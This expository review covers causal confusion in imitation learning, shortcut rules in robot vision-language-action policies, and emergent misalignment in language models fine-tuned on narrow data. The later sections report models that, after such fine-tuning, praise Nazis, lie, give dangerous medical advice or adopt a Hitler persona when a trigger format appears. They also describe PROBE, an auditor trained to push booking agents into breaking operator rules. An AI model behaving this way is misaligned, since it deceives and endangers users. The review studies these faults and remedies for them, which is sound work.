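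In one test, policies learned from intensive-care records whether to put a patient on a ventilator. The researchers added a variable that matched the doctor's action 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, so it was usually the opposite of what the doctor did. In the test environment, it matched 80% of the time. Ordinary cloning agreed with the doctors in 78.3% of test cases, the best competing method in 79.4%, and the new method in 85.5%. These figures measure agreement with past decisions, not how patients would have fared.

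The researchers also tried adding a simpler invariance penalty, invariant risk minimization, to existing imitation methods. In the control tasks, it generally did not improve performance and made training less stable. Their own method needs at least two environments in which the nuisance behaves differently. If the brake light works normally in every recorded car, comparing the cars does not show that the light is a nuisance.

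### Asking the teacher what matters

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for a place beside the bowl. To prevent this, the human teacher is asked to identify the relevant cues.

Linear algebra shows why more demonstrations don't help if the cup always stands in the same spot beside the bowl. Let c be the cup's position along a table, and let b be the position of that spot, which moves with the bowl. Suppose the robot computes where to reach as w₁c + w₂b. Because c = b in every demonstration, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data exactly, however many demonstrations there are. If somebody then moves the bowl by 20 cm and leaves the cup in place, the weights (1, 0) still give the right position, but (0, 1) miss it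 by 20 cm and (0.5, 0.5) by 10 cm.

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and says aloud what matters, such as the light on the coffee machine. The robot's camera can read each marker's position. During training, the network has to reproduce these positions as part of its internal description of the scene, and the program blacks out everything in the image except the objects the teacher marked or mentioned. A second network then learns to extract the same description from the full image, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

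In a simulated test, a robot learned to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table and then had to pick it up anywhere on the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded in the middle, where the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the familiar sides, CIVIL succeeded in more than 80% of cases and the others in more than half. Part of CIVIL's advantage may come from extra data, because it also trained on scenes with the block in random positions. These scenes included the marked positions but no demonstrated actions, so ordinary cloning cannot use them.

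Human gaze is another source of this information. *GABRIL* (2025) uses it during training to steer a policy towards the relevant parts of an image. It reports that adding gaze also improves OREO, an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Both markers and gaze depend on the teacher. If the teacher overlooks a cue that he uses, the training may remove it.

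### More data and newer networks

de Haan and colleagues used small networks and limited data, so the problem might have disappeared with scale. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with a simulator that produces fresh demonstrations as fast as a network can train on them. Scripts generate the demonstrations and imitate human habits, such as smooth movement and occasional mistakes. The policies use flow matching, a technique common in today's large robot models, which turns random noise into an action step by step.

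Giving a policy the last 25 states instead of only the current one lowered its prediction error but could still make it worse at the task. Park and Levine offer two explanations without choosing between them. The policy may be copying its previous action, as in causal confusion, or the larger input may make it more likely to meet unfamiliar combinations of values. Overfitting cannot be the reason, because the policy kept receiving new data.

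Another of their experiments changed only the scale of the inputs. The researchers multiplied the spatial coordinates by 0.1 or 10, which neither adds nor removes information. Training and validation errors were almost identical across scales, but success at the task differed substantially. The researchers then computed the script's actions in the states that the policies actually reached, and found that some policies departed further from those actions than others. So unlimited data of one kind did not determine how a policy would act in other states, and the arbitrary choice of units affected its behavior there. Most of their experiments average only two training runs, and the demonstrations are scripted rather than human, but the setup gives cloning more data than any real project could.

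Masks are also harder to choose in larger networks. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a causal mask into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without first disentangling the image. It reports better generalisation than the same kind of policy without the mask. But the network represents each image with 153,600 numbers, too many for a search to try every mask. With nothing hidden, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time. The paper suggests that training may rarely have included this case, so the figure is not a clean measure of causal confusion.

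In self-driving research, a policy's tendency to extend the car's past motion is called the *copycat problem*. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, argue that the usual tests hide it because the recorded future follows so closely from the recorded past. They trained a transformer on about 487,000 scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and built a test that keeps one second of history but changes the destination, so a car that went straight in the recording may now have to turn left. A policy that only continues its past motion will fail, but a policy that has seen too few left turns may fail too, so a failure alone does not prove copying. They report that adding trial-and-error training made their planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone.

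### When a causal mistake is an over-general rule

Causal confusion concerns which variables a policy depends on, and over-generality concerns the cases in which its action is wrong, but the two often occur together. The rule "keep driving while the brake light is off" is right in most of the recorded frames it covers, but it also covers every scene in which a pedestrian steps into the road. The recordings contradict this rule in the ten frames where the driver starts to brake, but cloning minimises the average error, so ten frames out of 1,000 count for little. An auditor can therefore look separately at the moments when the expert changes his action. In the invented recording, the brake-light rule is wrong in all 20 of them.

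The faulty Spanner rule is also a causal mistake, because it depends on how many spanners the worker carries, which the expert ignores on the way to the gate. Trial runs in two-spanner corridors don't expose the rule, so they could not show that the count should be hidden. Intervening on the starting state would expose the mistake. If the worker leaves the shed already carrying two spanners, the expert still picks up the next one, but the clone walks past it.

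Mistaking a cue for the cause does no harm if the two always occur together wherever the policy has to work. If the cup is beside the bowl in every kitchen, a robot that reaches beside the bowl always finds the cup. A wrong cue can also make a rule over-specific, as when a robot reaches for the cup only if it sees a bowl.

Conversely, a rule can be over-general even though it uses only true causes. An efficient expert leaves spare spanners behind, so its actions depend on both the number of spanners and the number of nuts. A clone might compare these counts correctly for one or two nuts but treat any larger number of nuts as two. Hiding either count would only make the clone worse, and a teacher who marked the spanners and nuts as relevant would be right. An auditor would have to test the clone with at least three nuts to find the fault.

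## Do today's general-purpose robot policies contain such rules?

The controllers in the causal-confusion experiments each learned a single task, whereas a *vision-language-action model* is meant to learn many. It is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one in three stages. They start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Next, they add a part that outputs movements and train the network on pooled demonstrations from many laboratories and robots. Finally, they fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and its tasks.

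Training these policies on demonstrations is behavioural cloning with the instruction as an additional input. Ignoring the instruction increases a policy's training loss only if the instruction would have helped it predict the demonstrated actions.

### When the scene gives the instruction away

People who record demonstrations often set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. Suppose every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". A policy that opens any cabinet it sees fits these recordings as well as a policy that reads the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the instruction ℓ and the action a can tell about each other once the image o is known:

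$$I(\ell; a \mid o) = H(\ell \mid o) - H(\ell \mid a, o) \le H(\ell \mid o)$$

Here H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains once the image is known. If every scene comes with only one instruction, H(ℓ | o) is zero, so the instruction cannot improve the prediction of the action. If a scene comes with two instructions equally often, knowing the instruction can reduce uncertainty about the action by up to one bit.

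To see how much standard tests depend on instructions, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without any. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of network trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects in four suites of ten tasks each. Without instructions, the policy scored 90.2% on the Spatial suite (97.8% with them), 99.6% on Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%), but only 9.8% on Goal (97.4%). In the Goal suite, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the policy can't tell from the image which task the user wants.

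These figures show that a policy can pass most of the tests without instructions, but not that a policy trained *with* instructions ignores them. The 97.4% on Goal shows that such a policy can use instructions when a task requires them. A third comparison supports the same conclusion more weakly. On two large collections of real recordings, the policy without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, which Lian and colleagues call comparable to the full policy's 0.08, although it is over 60% higher. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings.

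LangForce also proposes a remedy of the same name. During training, the network makes one pass in which its action-related units have access only to the image, and another in which they also have access to the instruction. An extra term in the loss rewards internal action features that help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. On the four tasks of SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. When a real arm picked up vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials.

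### Why pooling the data does not remove the problem

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that pooling demonstrations from many laboratories often doesn't break these pairings, because each laboratory contributes its own room, cameras and tasks. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of cola, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

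The researchers measured how much the opening images differed within each of 27 sub-datasets, and how far the sub-datasets lay from one another. Variety within a sub-dataset was far lower than in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets hardly overlapped. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let u stand for what the task depends on, such as the object and the instruction, and v for what it does not depend on, such as the camera angle. Take two equally large sub-datasets that have no values of u or v in common, and suppose u and v are independent within each. The correlation between them in the pooled data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

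$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where C adds up the variety within the sub-datasets, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the correlation is 1, so the angle gives the task away. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the correlation is 1/3. The angle still reveals which sub-dataset a scene belongs to, which narrows eight tasks down to four. To choose among those four, the policy has to look at the object or read the instruction.

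The correlation disappears if both sub-datasets contain the same tasks and angles in the same proportions. If the proportions differ, the correlation can remain even when the sub-datasets overlap. For example, if one laboratory records mostly cups from the left and another mostly plates from the right, the angle still predicts the object.

Xing and colleagues tested the account on LIBERO by training policies on two groups of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, and then testing them with the pairing reversed. Three kinds of policy went from no successes to some when the angles within each group became more varied or the groups moved closer together. More object positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that received none. But when the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten by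 giving each task its own angle, success with the reversed pairing dropped to zero, because each angle now identified one task.

They also fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0 policy on a real robot arm with two camera angles, each paired with its own object and instruction. When the angles were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task it had learned from that angle instead of the one instructed. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles, so that the angle no longer identified the object, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other angle raised success to 55%. Both changes also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the gain, but the disappearance of the wrong-task behaviour fits the account closely.

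Xing and colleagues suspect that when an image and an instruction predict the action equally well, the policy usually relies on the image, because images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. They support this with an analysis of linear models. Larger policies differ in this respect.

### Moving the object or changing the request

LIBERO's ordinary tests differ from its training tasks only by small shifts in where the objects start, so a policy can do well by repeating what it has seen. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. For policies that scored above 90% on the standard tests, success rates fell sharply when the objects' positions or the task changed. On the Goal suite with moved objects, π0 and an open policy called OpenVLA scored zero, while π0.5,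 the successor to π0, succeeded in 38% of trials.

Some individual runs were odder. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot took the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on air. It made nearly the same movements when they changed the instruction to "xxx". That last test shows that the wording had little influence, but it is hard to call the behavior an error, because no action is correct for a meaningless instruction.

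*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) tests newer policies on LIBERO-PRO, including CR, the policy it introduces. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Changed look | Changed wording | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 27.6 | 59.0 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| X-VLA | 78.4 | 82.9 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
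| VLA-Adapter | 73.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| π0.5 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| CR | 84.6 | 94.9 | 39.3 | 37.1 |

Most of the high numbers are in the first two columns. Wu and colleagues warn that these can make a policy that has memorised its movements look more capable than it is, because the right movements stay the same when an object changes colour or the user rephrases the request.

A policy could also score low on moved objects because it fails to recognise them or fumbles the grasp. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. On five tasks from the Object suite, five of the six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same,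 but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

To find out which cue had sent the arm there, the researchers kept the scene as it was in training but asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the object of the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training task. This is an *instruction shortcut*, in which the policy responds to the word "milk" by reaching for the milk's usual place. The rule "if the request is for milk, reach there" is over-general because it is right in every demonstration but wrong when somebody moves the milk.

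π0.5 contained more than this rule. Attention weights measure how strongly one part of a network's input draws on another. When the researchers moved an object, the attention from its name in the instruction followed it to the new place, which did not happen in π0. To check whether this affected the arm, they blocked one of two routes from the instruction to the action. On one route, the image features take in the instruction and the action units then read the image features. On the other, the action units read the instruction directly. The next counts use a stricter criterion, which excludes runs where the object's new place was also the usual place for another task.

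| π0.5 with moved objects | Runs that reached the object, of 200 |
|---|---|
| both routes open | 29 |
| route through the image blocked | 0 |
| direct route blocked | 64 |

The policy could therefore use the image to find the object, but the direct route often sent the arm back to the object's old position. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead the arm to the same place as long as the object stays where it was in training, so the ordinary test cannot reveal the conflict.

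Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step in generating an action, their method computes what each route contributes to the predicted movement, strengthens the contribution that comes through the image and removes the direct one. On the Object suite with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tests fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An existing method that strengthens the influence of the *whole* instruction lowered the number of runs that reached the moved soup from 21 of 50 to 5 of 50, because it also strengthened the pull towards the soup's usual place. Zhang and colleagues' correction did not help with barbecue sauce, for which π0.5's attention hardly favoured the right object.

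### Rules about how far a task has got

A policy can also learn a faulty rule about which step comes next. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests policies with objects and locations that all appeared in training, so a failure probably doesn't mean that the robot can't make the movement. In one task, packing a fast-food order, every demonstration starts with two burgers on the table, and the expert packs one of them before the fries. When the researchers gave the same instruction but started with one burger on the table, the policies skipped the burger and went for the fries. They apparently treated "one burger left" as a sign that the first step was done. Every demonstration fits that rule because none starts with only one burger.

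In another test, policies had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger. π0.5's success rate fell from an average of 52.5% on the two learned sequences to 5% on the new one, GR00T-N1.6's from 57.5% to 15%, and Being-H0.5's from 52.5% to 0%.

A coffee-making task gives clearer evidence of a rule, because one score falls far below chance. GR00T-N1.6 had to choose between two objects. It chose correctly in every trial when the instruction gave the position, "top" or "bottom", but in only 5% of trials when the instruction gave the colour and the objects had changed places. A policy that couldn't tell red from blue would have scored about 50%. According to the paper, the word "red" had come to trigger a downward movement because the red object had been at the bottom in training.

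The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a real arm and asked it to put all the fruit, a lemon and a mangosteen, into a basket. With both on the table, it packed the lemon and then the mangosteen. If the mangosteen was missing, it packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty spot. If the lemon was already in the basket at the start, the policy tended to freeze, even though the mangosteen was still on the table. The researchers suggest this happened because the image indicated a half-finished task while the arm's resting position indicated the beginning. When the lemon was absent altogether, it packed the mangosteen without trouble. The paper gives no success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how often each outcome occurs.

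### How much recent policies still lose

Newer policies perform better under many changes. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0, trained on LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tests. Without further training, the same policy succeeded in 80.03% of the 10,030 task variants in LIBERO-Plus. Its success rate was highest with different lighting (94.9%), different backgrounds (94.1%) and sensor noise (90.2%), lower with reworded instructions (83.9%) and different object layouts (79.1%), and lowest with different camera angles (65.7%) and a different starting pose of the robot (60.8%). These results come from one trained policy with one run per variant, but a policy that could only replay its demonstrations is unlikely to have done so well.

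A policy can score well on LIBERO-Plus and still rely on a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested their six policies on LIBERO-Plus's layout variants and on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects, leaving out the Long suite for LIBERO-PRO. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, layout | LIBERO-PRO, moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 73.2 | 5.8 |
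| π0 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 7.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 72.6 | 9.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 74.3 | 11.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 85.8 | 31.7 |

Both tests change where things are, but their results differ widely, probably partly because of how far the things moved. In a separate test, π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm. An arm heading for the old place may still correct its path if the object is nearby, so small shifts are a weak test of this rule.

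In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the highest average success rates with moved objects were 46.1% for RSS, which needs additional training, and 44.7% for π0.5 with the researchers' own correction. Both methods therefore failed in more than half of these runs. The correction involves no training on moved objects, but the researchers chose its two settings on tasks that included them.

Most of this evidence comes from policies fine-tuned on a few dozen simulated tasks. The fine-tuning could have created the rules, and a policy with broader training might not have them. The cola episode is some evidence against that, since those policies had learned from the pooled collection. The attention measurements also point to earlier training. π0.5 and π0 were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but they already differed before that fine-tuning in whether their attention followed a moved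 object.

A policy that fails after a change of camera may have learned a shortcut, or it may simply misjudge where things are in an unfamiliar picture. If it is misjudging positions, its errors should be scattered, such as closing the gripper beside the object or stopping. A shortcut should produce a particular wrong action. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, a change of camera made the arm carry out the other camera's task. An auditor can often distinguish these cases by recording what the robot did, but not by recording only success or failure. Training on more varied pictures of the same tasks may reduce sensitivity to the camera, but it can strengthen a shortcut if each task has its own camera angle.

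### Tracing a fault to particular demonstrations

Once a test has exposed a faulty rule, the developers need to know which recordings taught it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents a method called CUPID for this. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training the model again. Let J be the policy's expected success, θ its weights and ℓ(ξ, θ) its loss on a demonstration ξ. Giving ξ a little more weight in training shifts θ in the direction that reduces ℓ(ξ, θ), and the effect on success is approximately

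$$\Psi(\xi) = -\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\xi, \theta)$$

for each unit of added weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how strongly the other demonstrations resist the shift. The developers estimate the gradient of J from trial runs that they have marked as successes or failures. A demonstration with a negative Ψ makes the policy worse on those runs and is a candidate for removal, while one with a high Ψ shows what kind of recording to add.

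In one of Agia's experiments, a robot pulls books from a shelf. Background colour was correlated with pulling direction in the demonstrations, and the policy pulled according to the colour. CUPID identified the demonstrations that caused this fault, and the policy did better after training on a rebalanced set.

Rebalancing a dataset can mean discarding most of it or recording many more demonstrations. Suppose that, in 100 demonstrations, the expert pulls sideways 45 times and upwards 5 times in front of a pale background, and sideways 5 times and upwards 45 times in front of a dark one. The background colour then predicts the direction in 90% of cases. Deleting demonstrations until all four combinations are equally common leaves only 20, while recording new ones until each combination has 45 requires 80 more. If the rare combinations were missing entirely, deleting demonstrations could not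 separate colour from direction. The developers would have to record the missing combinations, much as Xing and colleagues recorded their third object from both cameras.

The method also needs trial runs that fail. If the robot pulls books only in front of backgrounds that match the right direction, every run succeeds and there is no failure to trace. The method would miss the faulty Spanner rule for the same reason, and that rule's demonstrations contain no bad examples to delete.

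## Do language models fine-tuned on example answers learn such rules too?

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text (*pretraining*) and then often fine-tune it on example answers, which is behavioural cloning on text. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the examples. As for any policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the expert's choice, here summed over the tokens of the answer. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models this way and computed the loss only on the answer tokens. If every example answers a programming request, the model's replies to a question about history or a remark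 about being bored depend on what it learned in pretraining and how fine-tuning happens to change it.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how large that change can be. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on ordinary programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call such answers misaligned, and they call the spread of misalignment from a narrow dataset *emergent misalignment*.

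Two control datasets narrow down the cause. In the first, the same requests receive secure code. In the second, the answers contain the same insecure code, but the user asks for it and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The effect therefore requires training on insecure code that the user did not want.

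How often the effect appears depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. GPT-4o showed the effect again. The table shows how many points lower each open model scored after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, in two training runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

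| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no effect | no effect |

Only two of the 12 showed the effect in both runs. But a model that doesn't become misaligned after training on insecure code may still do so after training on other data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on medical data.

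### Harmless examples with broad effects

The examples need not be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer questions about taste with unpopular preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas a model trained on popular preferences did not.

In later work, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse this dataset. Its 90 questions all ask for an unusual answer format, and they are mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples without that format. On ordinary prompts, the trained model still identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler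 in 31% of answers, and 11% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. The model had learned an identity from individually innocuous facts, and when to adopt it.

### Why training might favour the broad rule

A narrow rule, such as "write insecure code when asked for code", would fit the insecure-code examples as well as a broad rule would. Tan and colleagues mention two possible reasons why models learn a broader one. The broad solution may be more stable, or it may appear late in training, after the model has learned the task.

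*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 paper, tried different learning schedules, but none led to a solution without the broad effect. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell. The paper leaves open whether the runs all reached the same solution or different ones that all produce the broad effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a clearer gap in time between models learning to write insecure code and becoming broadly misaligned. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that version had already acquired 93% of the coding skill. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, developers could have stopped there and kept at least 90% of the skill. This fits the idea that the narrow behaviour comes first, but the early versions may already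 have been slightly misaligned, because a small difference can fail to reach significance. After medical fine-tuning, where the training topic is closer to the harm, early stopping avoided the problem in only 67% of cases.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients, the directions in which single examples would shift a model's weights, for the insecure-code dataset and the one with legitimate requests. After subtracting the average gradient, Giordani found that gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets often pointed in unrelated or opposite ones. The opposition is weak evidence, because subtracting a shared average from two groups puts them on opposite sides of it. But the difference between the groups is real, and it has to come from the requests, since the two datasets have identical answers.

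How the text is presented matters even without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, also from 2026, put eight pieces of harmful financial advice into a model's prompt and then asked unrelated questions. Of the scored replies, 32.4% were misaligned when the advice appeared as earlier answers by the assistant, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. With advice on extreme sports, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. The model apparently infers how to behave from examples of its own conduct much more than from other text.

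### Stating the context in the training prompt

If models generalise from what an answer implies about the assistant, a developer can try to supply a different explanation for the answer. Tan and colleagues do this with *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when the model is in use.

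They suggest that the instruction works by making the answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives some flawed token a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Training pushes up the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. That quantity falls from 0.99 to 0.5, so there is less pressure to change the model in general.

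The method can suppress one habit while leaving another. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits and kept them on other topics. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. On insecure code, the "malicious, evil" instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only that the model writes code did not. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that instructions which elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many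 candidate instructions without a training run for each.

The remedy often adds a condition to the broad rule instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when later prompts contained no such instruction. When the prompt included the training instruction, those models almost always called themselves Hitler. Many also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, so the instruction's wording seems to have mattered more than its meaning.

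The control with legitimate requests has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing material for a class to the same questions. With the note added, models trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%).

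### Is this an over-general rule?

In the corridor, the rule "two is enough" fits every demonstration but fails at the third spanner. The rule "answer as a malicious assistant would" likewise fits every insecure-code example, but it also applies to questions about history, medicine and boredom. The controls support this comparison, because changing the request or the answer in the examples removes most of the effect. The harmful answers also support it, because they concern subjects that no example mentions.

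The broad rule is wrong in either case. The narrow rule would have been acceptable if the developers wanted a tool that produces flawed code for security training. If the flaws got into the data by accident, the narrow rule is wrong too, and the demonstrations need correcting.

The comparison is weaker on consistency, because the corridor policy walks past the third spanner every time, while most answers from the original insecure-code models were normal. At best, the rule describes a shift in probabilities. It is also hard to say which behaviour the rule predicts. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which kinds they showed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had become more likely to give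 harmful answers to innocent questions after training on risky financial advice, and saw no strong change in how likely it was to help with harmful requests.

Rao and colleagues also found a shortcut in their own experiment, where the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misaligned model, and more bad advice did not misalign it again. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the cured model again. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

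The other difficulty is pretraining. The pretraining text probably described many malicious characters, so the models would not have had to construct one from 6,000 pieces of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites evidence that separately fine-tuned models share similar internal directions associated with misalignment, which is easier to explain if fine-tuning strengthens something already there. Giordani goes further and argues that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier safety training. In his tests, safety training made a Qwen model give a much lower probability to a sentence about killing dangerous humans, and fine-tuning brought that probability nearly back to its original level. This alone doesn't easily explain the Hitler result, since nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler before its safety training.

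An auditor who lists only the short rules that fit the demonstrations could therefore miss the most likely fault. With a language model, it also helps to ask what sort of person would write the example answers and what else that person would say.

### Checks before release

A developer who has the training data can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers and compare the two models. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets. They also left out test questions on the training topic, because insecure code from a model trained on insecure code isn't evidence that the model learned a broader rule. They measured general ability separately to avoid mistaking confused answers for malicious ones.

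Ordinary test questions can miss these rules, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. On plain questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25.0% were misaligned. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Developers can look for conditions that trigger misaligned answers by putting the topics, formats and instructions of the training data into otherwise unrelated questions.

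### A trained auditor for agents with tools

Many language models now act as agents, which call software tools to search a database or make a booking. A harmful step may then appear only in a tool call, and only after several turns of conversation. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, train a second language model to play a customer and steer such an agent into breaking its operator's written requirements. (They call these requirements "policies", in the sense of company policy.)

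The test case is a simulated flight-booking assistant with eight tools and 20 requirements, such as quoting prices only in US dollars or asking for confirmation before a booking. The assistant's instructions deliberately leave some difficult cases open. The auditor sees only the conversation, as a customer would. A program called a *verifier* checks each requirement against the full record of messages, tool calls, tool outputs and database changes. In one run, the auditor asked for a flight without naming the departure airport. The assistant asked for it but also sent a search with that field missing. The reply looked correct, so the violation was visible only in the record of tool calls.

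During training, the auditor earns a reward for each violation, weighted by its severity σ:

$$r_{\text{viol}} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i\, v_i\, d(n_i), \qquad d(1)=1,\quad d(2)=\tfrac12,\quad d(n)=0 \ \text{ for } n>2$$

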